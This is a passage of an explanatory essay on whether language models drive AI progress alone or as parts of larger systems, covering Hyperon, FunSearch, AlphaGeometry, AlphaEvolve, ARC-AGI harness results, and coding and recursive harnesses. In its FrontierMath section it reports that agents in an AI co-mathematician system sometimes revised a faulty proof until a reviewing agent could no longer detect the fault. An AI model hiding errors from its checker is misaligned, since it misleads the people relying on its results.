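Goertzel rejects an agent loop controlled by the language model for the same reason. If a calculator and a memory can communicate only through the model, the system can use only what the model can represent. He thinks the parts need a more flexible shared medium. He used travel as an example of what was missing in 2023, when models could pick hotels and attractions but couldn't handle a moderately complicated trip as a human travel agent would.

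OpenCog Hyperon, the system he is developing instead, is built around a shared network of knowledge called the Atomspace, which several programs read and write. One reasons with logic and probabilities, another evolves small programs, and others blend concepts or direct the system's attention. The language model is in a separate "Neural Space". Software translates between English and Hyperon's own programming language so that the model and the other parts can query each other.

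To plan the trip, the model would turn the parents' message into entries in the network: two adults, one toddler, seven nights, $4,000. It would also read hotel reviews and turn a complaint about a broken lift into a fact with a probability. The reasoning program could then infer that a family with a pushchair should avoid the fourth floor, and another program could search for combinations of flights and hotels within the budget. The model would write the final reply but would not control the process.

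Goertzel's team has tried something similar on a small scale with music searches. When they asked GPT-4 for pop with no vocals, its suggestions included songs by Ed Sheeran and Coldplay. They then used a model only to translate requests into tags for mood, movement and type of voice, and sent the tags to an ordinary music search engine, which worked reasonably well.

Of the systems described so far, Hyperon gives the language model the smallest share of the intelligence, with most of the abstract understanding in other components. Other researchers have also proposed systems in which the language model is not central. Yoshua Bengio and Edward Hu would combine it with a module that looks for concise explanations and another that learns from rewards, and Yann LeCun has proposed his own modular architecture.

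Some of Goertzel's reasons have weakened since 2023. He expected human-level complex reasoning to need substantial parts beyond the language model, but Corrêa and colleagues found that models could write valid plans of more than 200 steps without tools. He also proposed a test of progress toward human-level AI, at least in app design: whether a system led by a language model could build an app that finds background music for advertisements from a one-sentence request. He wasn't sure that upgraded models would ever manage it, but coding agents probably can now. His complaint that models lack a lasting record of their own experience has held up much better.

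The case for Hyperon is still mostly theoretical. Goertzel's paper explains how the parts would fit together, with toy examples, and no well-known result since then shows Hyperon handling a broad range of tasks better than a language model in a harness. He also runs SingularityNET, which develops Hyperon, so he is not a neutral judge. An ablation that replaced the Atomspace and its reasoning programs with ordinary tools and notes would be more convincing. If Hyperon performed almost as well after the change, the design would be mistaken. Goertzel would have a good case if Hyperon with a weak language model could handle unfamiliar tasks better than a strong model in an ordinary harness.

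### Many systems together

Hyperon is a single system whose parts are designed to work together. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general ability may not need to be in one system. He expected developers to build AI services that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and to automate more and more of the work of building them. Together, these "comprehensive AI services", as he called them, could eventually do almost anything people wanted, including developing new services. He wrote before GPT-3, and his argument doesn't depend on language models.

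The parents would use one service to search for flights, another to compare hotels and another to assemble the itinerary. None would need knowledge or goals beyond its own job. If the parents wanted a beach with shallow water and no service could find one, development services would gather the data and build a service that could. Fixed weights are much less of a defect in this design, because Drexler separates learning from competence. The flight service can be competent without learning anything from the family, as long as something else learns how to build a better one.

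It's less clear that this avoids the need for a general intelligence. A service that could build a competent system for any task, including tasks nobody had thought of, would look a lot like one. Drexler answers that development can also be split into narrower jobs, such as collecting data, proposing designs and testing them. He would be wrong if that work turned out to need one system that understands the whole project. Developers have also moved away from his picture in one respect, since a single language model can now translate documents, write code and suggest hotels.

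Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a similar idea about language-model agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills and access to different things, although no single agent is general. They present this as a possibility that safety researchers should prepare for, not as something that has already happened. They worry that tests of individual agents could miss what the group can do, so they propose controlled markets with records, reputations and human oversight.

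In a patchwork, the parents' assistant would ask an airline's agent for seats, a hotel's agent for a room with a cot and a bank's agent for payment. Some of what these agents contribute is permission rather than intelligence. The airline's agent can reserve a seat because the airline lets it, and a much cleverer agent couldn't do so without that permission.

Human organisations give the hypothesis only limited support. A company can build an airliner that no employee could build alone, so a group can do more than any of its members. But every employee already has general intelligence, so the example doesn't show that members without general intelligence can form a group that has it.

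Any one model could hold a small or very large share of the system's intelligence, depending on how much the agents differ. If the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project all ran on the same model, they were a very large group but not much of a patchwork. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, as Ferreira found, and giving them different roles wouldn't necessarily change that.

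To test the patchwork hypothesis, someone could give the best single model the same tools, permissions and total computing power as the whole group. If the model did as well on trips and on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, the generality came from the model, and the network added only labour and access. The hypothesis would be much more plausible if the group succeeded where each member failed, and did worse when copies of its best member replaced the others.

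## Have systems built around a language model done what the model alone could not?

Hyperon and the patchwork hypothesis still lack a decisive test, but several simpler systems have produced measurable results. In some cases, researchers also removed or replaced a part to see how much the result depended on it. These comparisons are the best evidence on the component view's second claim, that a language model is useful as part of something more capable.

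### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a system built around a language model, beat the best known answers to the cap set problem, an open problem in mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and its results.

The problem is to find the largest possible cap set, which is a collection of points with no three in a line. Each point's coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, and three different points are in a line if their coordinates add up to 0, 3 or 6 in every position. With two coordinates, the largest cap set has four points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (2,2) would put three points in a line, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to 3 in both positions. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only for up to six coordinates.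 With eight, there are 6,561 points and far too many collections to try them all.

Checking an answer is easy, though, because any two points determine the third point on their line. To check a set of 512 points, a program only has to look up the third point for each of the 130,816 pairs.

FunSearch starts from a human-written skeleton program. The skeleton begins with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't create a line. The language model writes only the short function that assigns the priorities. An evaluator runs the program, throws it out if it crashes or breaks the rules, and otherwise scores it by the size of the set it builds. A database stores the programs that work. For the next prompt, the software picks two of them, favouring short ones with high scores, and asks the model to write a new version.

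The database keeps its programs in separate groups, called islands, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. Every four hours, the software empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island. The model's weights never change, so whatever the system gains during a run is stored in the database.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, and the reported results took on the order of a million outputs from the language model.

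*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that the model did not produce a winning program straight away. The model therefore needed the search. The same paper reports that the FunSearch team tried other methods of finding the same admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. The team failed with a SAT solver (a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints), a genetic algorithm that made random mutations, and a different language model. The search therefore seems to have needed something better than random changes. The other model's failure is hard to reconcile with Romera-Paredes and colleagues' remark that their results weren't very sensitive to the choice of model, as long as it had trained on enough code.

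They believe the model used little information about the problem and was mainly a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

People also contributed to FunSearch's results. Admissible sets give a lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with each extra coordinate, and FunSearch raised that bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically. When they had FunSearch search only for symmetric admissible sets, the bound rose to 2.2202. *X-evolve* (2025), which also pairs a language model with evolutionary search, has since raised it to 2.2203. The true value could be as high as 2.756.

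### Olympiad geometry with and without the model

AlphaGeometry makes it easier to separate the language model's contribution, because its symbolic engine can also work alone. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine applies rules of geometry and algebra until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, the language model proposes adding something to the diagram, such as the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so the engine can deduce that the angles are equal. Choosing what to add is the hard part, because there are infinitely many possibilities.

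Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, tested the system on 30 problems from International Mathematical Olympiads since 2000.

| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting additions | 15 |
| Engine, with human-written rules suggesting additions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

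The whole system solved 11 more problems than the engine alone. Extra computing doesn't explain the difference. The version with human-written rules had a similar amount, and AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with less than 2% of its usual search budget. The comparison doesn't include AlphaGeometry's language model without the engine, so the closest result for a model alone is GPT-4's score of zero.

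But AlphaGeometry's language model, unlike GPT-4, was trained only on geometry. The team trained it from scratch on 100 million theorems and proofs that the symbolic engine had generated from random diagrams. When GPT-4 took its place, the system solved only one more problem than the engine alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a specially trained language model in such a system, but much weaker evidence for using a general one, at least as general models were then. DeepMind has since replaced the system with AlphaGeometry 2, which it used for the geometry problem at the 2024 Olympiad, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

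### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can change a whole file with hundreds of lines, while FunSearch could change one function of up to about 20 lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). AlphaEvolve used two general-purpose Gemini models, a fast one that made many suggestions and a more capable one that made fewer but better ones. The prompts could include instructions, research papers and the results of earlier attempts.

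AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and then within them takes 7 × 7 = 49.

Saving one multiplication hardly matters by itself, but the saving compounds when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices this way takes five levels of recursion, so the number of multiplications falls from 49⁵ to 48⁵, or from about 282 million to 255 million.

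However, a post on the mathematics software forum MaplePrimes, *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, points out that a method Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 already multiplied 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Winograd's method relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks, so it can't be used repeatedly on the blocks of a larger matrix. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods in a footnote. According to Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, 48 is still the fewest multiplications known for a method that can be used repeatedly. AlphaEvolve's method needed complex numbers, but there is now a 48-multiplication method that uses only fractions.

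The models produced the 48-step method indirectly, by rewriting a program that searches for such methods. They started from a standard optimisation algorithm. The evaluator ran each new version and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached. It also rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers, so that only exactly correct methods counted. The winning program came from 15 successive changes.

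Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve, one at a time, and ran it again on matrix multiplication. Results got worse when they used only a small model, and when they kept giving the models the original program instead of letting them build on earlier successes. Results also got worse when they took the background information out of the prompts or allowed changes to only one function. On another problem, about how many equal spheres can touch a central one, they tested only the background information and building on earlier successes, and both helped. These are a company's tests of its own system, with three runs per setting, but they're the most direct evidence that a strong general model and the software around it each improved the results.

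On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. In 2026 it raised the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers by one each, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai (*AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*). One of them, R(3,13), is the smallest group size that guarantees either 3 people who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers. Its lower bound rose from 60 to 61.

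Other groups have had similar success without DeepMind's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (2026) describes a coding agent, built on Claude, that wrote its own program for packing 27 circles into a square and beat a 2011 record by only about 0.023%. The account is the company's own, but a separate program can check the arrangement in a fraction of a second.

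### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

A comparison from September 2026 changes much less. It keeps the model fixed and varies how the harness handles the model's memory.

The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what the actions do and make a plan. People can solve every game. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with that baseline, so finishing a level by trying everything earns less credit.

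ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

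| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. The harnesses differ by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort. The adapter's run at maximum effort also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

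ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like basis for comparing models from different companies. On that basis, Astra's 62.7% should be compared with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored. The comparison that spread, 99.9% against 7.8%, mixes the two harnesses. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. To measure what the harness contributes, one should instead compare Astra's scores in the two harnesses.

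OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and it lost the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it off, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

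This is strong evidence that the system around the model matters, but the model still matters a great deal. The adapter has no knowledge of the games, no search program and no checker. It mostly preserves what Astra has already worked out. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also play badly, but that wouldn't mean their memory had produced the plan. With the harness unchanged, switching from Sol to Astra raised the Standard score by 55 points. With settings much like the adapter's, Sol scored only 38.3%, although on a different set of games.

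A more elaborate harness might contribute more. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 completed every level in Strands' own harness, while the model's official score was 30.16%. If that result is reproduced under ARC Prize's conditions, the right harness can make up for a very large difference between models, at least on these games.

Astra can also write some of the tools in the system around it. ARC Prize tested the model in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, and it compared its predictions with what happened.

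### What happens without an exact checker

FunSearch, AlphaGeometry and AlphaEvolve (in its mathematical work) resembled LLM-Modulo in that they rejected bad suggestions with an exact check that took little computation. FunSearch could therefore succeed with a fast, fairly weak model.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues said FunSearch works best on tasks with a fast evaluator, a score that shows small improvements, and a skeleton with one part left to fill in. They excluded mathematical proofs because a proof is either valid or not, so nothing shows whether a search is getting closer. But a Chinese newspaper article, 齐鲁晚报's *AI又双叒攻克数学了？* (2026), reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for proofs and has a computer program verify them, has since solved nine previously unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

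Another DeepMind system, Aletheia, worked on Erdős's problems using a language model to check solutions instead of an exact checker. One component proposed a solution, another looked for errors and a third made revisions. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that DeepMind ran it on 700 open problems in December 2025. Of the 200 answers that people could clearly evaluate, 137 were wrong and only 6.5% were useful, so experts had to read about 15 answers to find each useful one.

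The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the checker's effect. But it does show that an exact checker lets a computer reject the failures, so people see only the answers that pass. Without one, bad answers reach people too, and the system can produce them much faster than experts can read them.

Someone also has to build the exact checkers. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a service that supplies the models, the database and the software that builds the prompts, but customers are responsible for the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They often didn't know exactly what they wanted until they had seen a few results. This work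 might never end in fields where nobody can say precisely what a good answer is.

An approximate checker can be good enough if someone tests the result afterwards. Google had AlphaEvolve improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, and scored each version in a simulator. The company then tested the winning rule on recent workloads it hadn't used in the search, and measured it again after deploying it. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

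Improving a program's score on one set of tests does not always improve its score on another. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. For programming-contest problems, it rescored the programs that had done best on the public tests using the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, which means they improved the public score but not the private one. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

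The gains from better memory may carry over more easily to fields such as law and history. Neither ARC-AGI-3 harness checks Astra's plans, and a lawyer or historian would also benefit from an assistant that keeps track of its own reasoning. But each action in these games produces an immediate, predictable change on the screen, and the player can see when it reaches a new level. Legal and historical work rarely gives such clear feedback, and better memory can't provide it.

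### Does the model or the search deserve the credit?

If each part of a system is credited with the drop in score when it is removed, the credits can add up to more than the full score. AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems, and 11 fewer without its language model. If the language model alone would have solved none, as GPT-4 did, then removing the engine would lower the score by 25, and the two parts would be credited with 36 problems in total.

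The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. The engine adds 14 problems if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, for an average of 19.5. The model adds none if it comes first and 11 if it comes second, an average of 5.5, and the two averages add up to 25. With GPT-4 in the model's place, the engine's share would be 14.5 and GPT-4's only 0.5. So this calculation can divide the credit within a particular system but can't establish what language models contribute in general.

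The elaborate parts of the evolutionary systems' search may deserve less credit than they seem to. Pelleriti and colleagues ran each search for 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting one, so most rounds contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines that an earlier change had deleted. The most common change was to adjust a number, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary ones.

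This is compatible with AlphaEvolve's ablation, which compared evolution with starting from the same program every time. A system evidently benefits from building on its best results, but it may not need islands and a sophisticated database to do so. Cognizant's circle-packing agent fits this explanation, since it worked by repeatedly writing, testing and revising its own code.

The model's contribution also seems to have grown. Novikov and colleagues say that FunSearch needed millions of model outputs and gained nothing from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and does better as the models improve. A search that tries a thousand times fewer programs must get much more out of each one, so it depends more on the model that writes them.

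## Do the surrounding parts get absorbed as models improve?

AlphaEvolve needed far fewer attempts than FunSearch, partly because it used better models. Supporters of the scaling view expect this to continue. They argue that engineers add parts to make up for a model's current weaknesses, and that the parts become unnecessary once later training removes those weaknesses. If they are right, the component view will eventually stop being true.

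### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

The argument usually starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), who is a critic of language models. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argues that researchers who build their own understanding of a problem into a program improve it at first, but their progress levels off, and simpler methods that can use much more computation overtake them.

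The computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed the researchers who had been trying to program human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's essay names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, though people often cite it as an argument for bigger neural networks. The chess program that beat Kasparov relied on search, and learning played little part in it. Sutton objects to building in human knowledge, and wants developers to build in only general methods for discovering it. He would expect a hand-written procedure for planning family holidays to be outperformed by more general methods. A program that searches through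 thousands of candidate plans might last, because it can use more computation.

So the essay doesn't predict that everything will end up inside one set of weights. AlphaGo's tree search ran outside its neural networks. Sutton also chose his own examples, and one is less one-sided than the rest, because he notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, a structure that people designed.

### A prompt that became training

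In 2022, getting a language model to reason depended largely on how the prompt was worded. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that one OpenAI model's score on simple arithmetic word problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7% when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The model could then build on the steps it had already written.

Developers then trained models to do this without the prompt. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training one in January 2025. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes many solutions to a problem with a known answer, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. During this training, the score of DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American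 high-school students.

R1-Zero is the clearest case of absorption. The prompt was dropped, and the answer-checking program moved into training, so users of the finished model don't need it. Even so, a majority vote over many of R1-Zero's answers, taken outside the model, raised its score to 86.7%.

### From silver to gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of them and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

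A year later, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general-purpose reasoning model.

Google no longer needed the translators or the formal language, but it still adapted the model for the task. It gave this version extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions, and added general tips about Olympiad problems to its instructions. Some of the specialist help had moved into training, and some was still in the prompt.

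Lean had also guaranteed that the proofs were correct, whereas in 2025 people had to grade them. AlphaProof Nexus was still using formal verification for its Erdős proofs in 2026. Another Google system, described in *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026), writes informal proofs, and the paper says that adding a formal prover such as AlphaProof would increase confidence in them. Models no longer need the formal checker to find Olympiad proofs, but it is still useful for confirming that a new proof is correct.

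### FrontierMath and the AI co-mathematician

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a harder test, in direct response to the silver medal, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by a mathematician who later wrote problems for the test. AI systems could solve about 2% of the problems at first, and people felt they wouldn't pass 5% for years. Within months they reached 10% to 25%. In May 2025, Epoch flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write Tier 4, a set of problems hard enough to occupy a professional.

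Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an early record of 13% on the benchmark, by GPT-5 Pro with web search and code execution. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that count towards the score, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

In May 2026, the AI co-mathematician took the lead by solving 23 of the 48 problems (48%), while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. A coordinating agent divides each project into parallel workstreams. The agents in each workstream can search the literature, write and run code, or use Gemini Deep Think to look for a proof, and reviewing agents send back flawed work. The system uses ordinary commercial models with no special training.

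The surroundings therefore seem to have more than doubled the score, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Epoch's usual harness limits how many tokens a model can use, while Zheng and colleagues set no such limit and let their system spend up to 48 hours on each problem. They also found that the reviewers could make things worse, because an agent that couldn't repair a faulty argument would sometimes revise it until the reviewer could no longer detect the fault.

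Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The two systems took different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026.

If the co-mathematician had failed all 19 of those problems and would have solved all 12 of the corrected ones, its revised score would be 35 out of 41, or about 85%. Astra scored higher than even this very generous estimate, so the revision may account for some of the improvement, but not all of it.

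Epoch's set-up for the revised test has a Python tool but no coordinator, workstreams or reviewers, so a strong model apparently doesn't need those other parts for problems of this kind. A problem about geometric tilings from Google's own tests shows why the Python tool might matter. The co-mathematician turned the problem into a logical puzzle and ran an existing solver on it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think tried to solve it by theory alone, which was far harder. A better model might decide to use the solver without help, but it would still need somewhere to run it.

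### Two months on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzles rather than games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that led the verified leaderboard in early February 2026 with 72.9%. Johan Land, an independent researcher, designed it to collect up to 29 answers to each puzzle, 21 of them from GPT-5.2 and the rest from Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some calls presented the grids as text, some presented them as pictures, and others asked for a program to transform the grid. Three more calls to GPT-5.2 then reviewed all the answers with their reasoning, and each chose two.

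GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model at the time, scored 54.2%. Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, compared with $15.72 for GPT-5.2 Pro and $1.90 for the ordinary GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9%.

Days after ARC Prize announced Land's result, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. The model overtook an elaborate system, but less quickly than the announcements suggest, because Land had submitted his system on 15 December 2025, two months before the model came out. Land expected something like this. He thinks stronger models would raise his method's score but shrink its lead over the best of them.

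It's also unclear whether Land's method was absorbed into the model or copied in the software around it. Google has described Deep Think as a mode that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers, so the service may be generating and comparing candidates, much as Land's program did. People outside the company see one model name and one answer, so they can't tell how much of the search is in the weights and how much is in software.

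In Land's experiments, telling the models how to reason made the results worse, and so did having them revise their answers repeatedly, because both made the candidate answers too similar. Using judges to choose among the candidates solved seven more of the public test grids than a majority vote would have. As one would expect from Sutton's essay, human advice about how to think did harm, while a broader search and a better way of choosing helped.

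### Elaborate and minimal coding harnesses

In 2024, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, a harness with special commands for viewing and editing files, because models then performed poorly with an ordinary command line. The following year, the same group released mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a command line. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved about 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs.

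That figure is less impressive than it once seemed. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the benchmark's problems were also in models' training data. A model that has memorized a bug's fix needs little from a harness, so the benchmark may have made minimal harnesses look better than they are.

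Newer comparisons on other tasks still find little difference in success rates. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (Nikola Jurkovic, 2026) compared the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models with METR's default harnesses, one of which is the simple ReAct loop. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with its own company's harness.

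Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran the same 80 private tasks in each model maker's harness and in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. But with so few tasks, Anthropic's harness could be as much as 10 points worse or 7.5 points better than the neutral one. The effect may also depend on the kind of task. Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on tasks from software projects and nearly 24 points better on programming-contest problems, although Arjmandi separated the two only after seeing the data.

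The differences in token use and cost are much larger. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ran Kimi K3 in 12 configurations and got success rates from 50% to 66.7%. Each configuration had only 30 runs, so the best had only five more successes than the worst. The typical cost per task ranged from $1.05 to $18.34. These results call for some caution because Runta ran the test on its own commercial platform.

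These gaps in success are much smaller than the gap between Astra's two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3. That may be because coding harnesses generally let the model see what it has done so far, and a project's files preserve the model's work in any case. If so, a harness matters a great deal when it discards something the model needs, and much less otherwise.

None of these researchers tested a coding model without any harness, since it could not have opened a file or run a test. The special editing commands have largely disappeared, but the files, the command line and the loop of repeated calls remain. Better models may even use the loop more. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests agents with mini-SWE-agent, raised the step limit from 250 to 500 for newer models to give them more room to explore.

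### Language models as scaffolds

Alex Zhang, a researcher at MIT, draws the opposite conclusion from the progress of models. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026), he agrees that concentrating on the neural network was a good bet from 2017 on, and he doesn't think scaling is over. But he argues that the networks are now so good that people underuse them, and that clever arrangements of model calls can bring large improvements without expensive training. He predicts that the "language models" of the near future will be what people now call scaffolds.

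Whether the surrounding parts get absorbed depends partly on what counts as a language model. Zhang defines one as any probabilistic function from text to text. A network inside a harness takes in text and returns text, so by his definition the network and harness together are a language model. This definition is not evidence that the combination works better than the network alone, but it may fit how companies sell systems such as Deep Think.

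Zhang's own bet is a design he had published two months earlier. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes a way for models to handle prompts that are too long for the context window, or long enough to make the answers worse.

Suppose a historian has 5,000 letters and wants to find every pair of writers who gave conflicting accounts of the same event. An ordinary harness would put as many letters as possible into the context window. A recursive language model stores them as a variable in a Python session and gives the network only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The network then writes code, which might split the text into letters, call a language model on each one to list the events it describes, and save the lists. Because the call is inside a loop, a few lines of code can start thousands of calls. The network receives a shortened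 version of the code's output and can write more code until it has an answer.

The table gives GPT-5's scores in percent. In the second column of scores, the model could write code but not call other models. In the last column, the models it called could make calls of their own, up to three levels deep.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Stored prompt and code | With one level of calls | With up to three levels |
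|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labelling and counting items in a long list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparing pairs of items in a long list | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 on its own scored zero on the documents because they came to at least 6 million tokens and its context window holds 272,000. A big enough window might solve that, but it wouldn't solve the last task, where the list was only about 32,000 tokens and already fit. That task was hard because it required so many comparisons, which a program can loop through without skipping any.

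Most of the gain on the code questions and the documents came from storing the prompt outside the model, and the further calls added little. An ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94%, slightly better than any of the recursive versions. Further calls can also lower scores. With a different model, Qwen3-Coder, the score on the code questions fell from 66% without further calls to 44% with three levels of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to syntax errors in the model's code, which spread to the calls below.

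### What training can absorb

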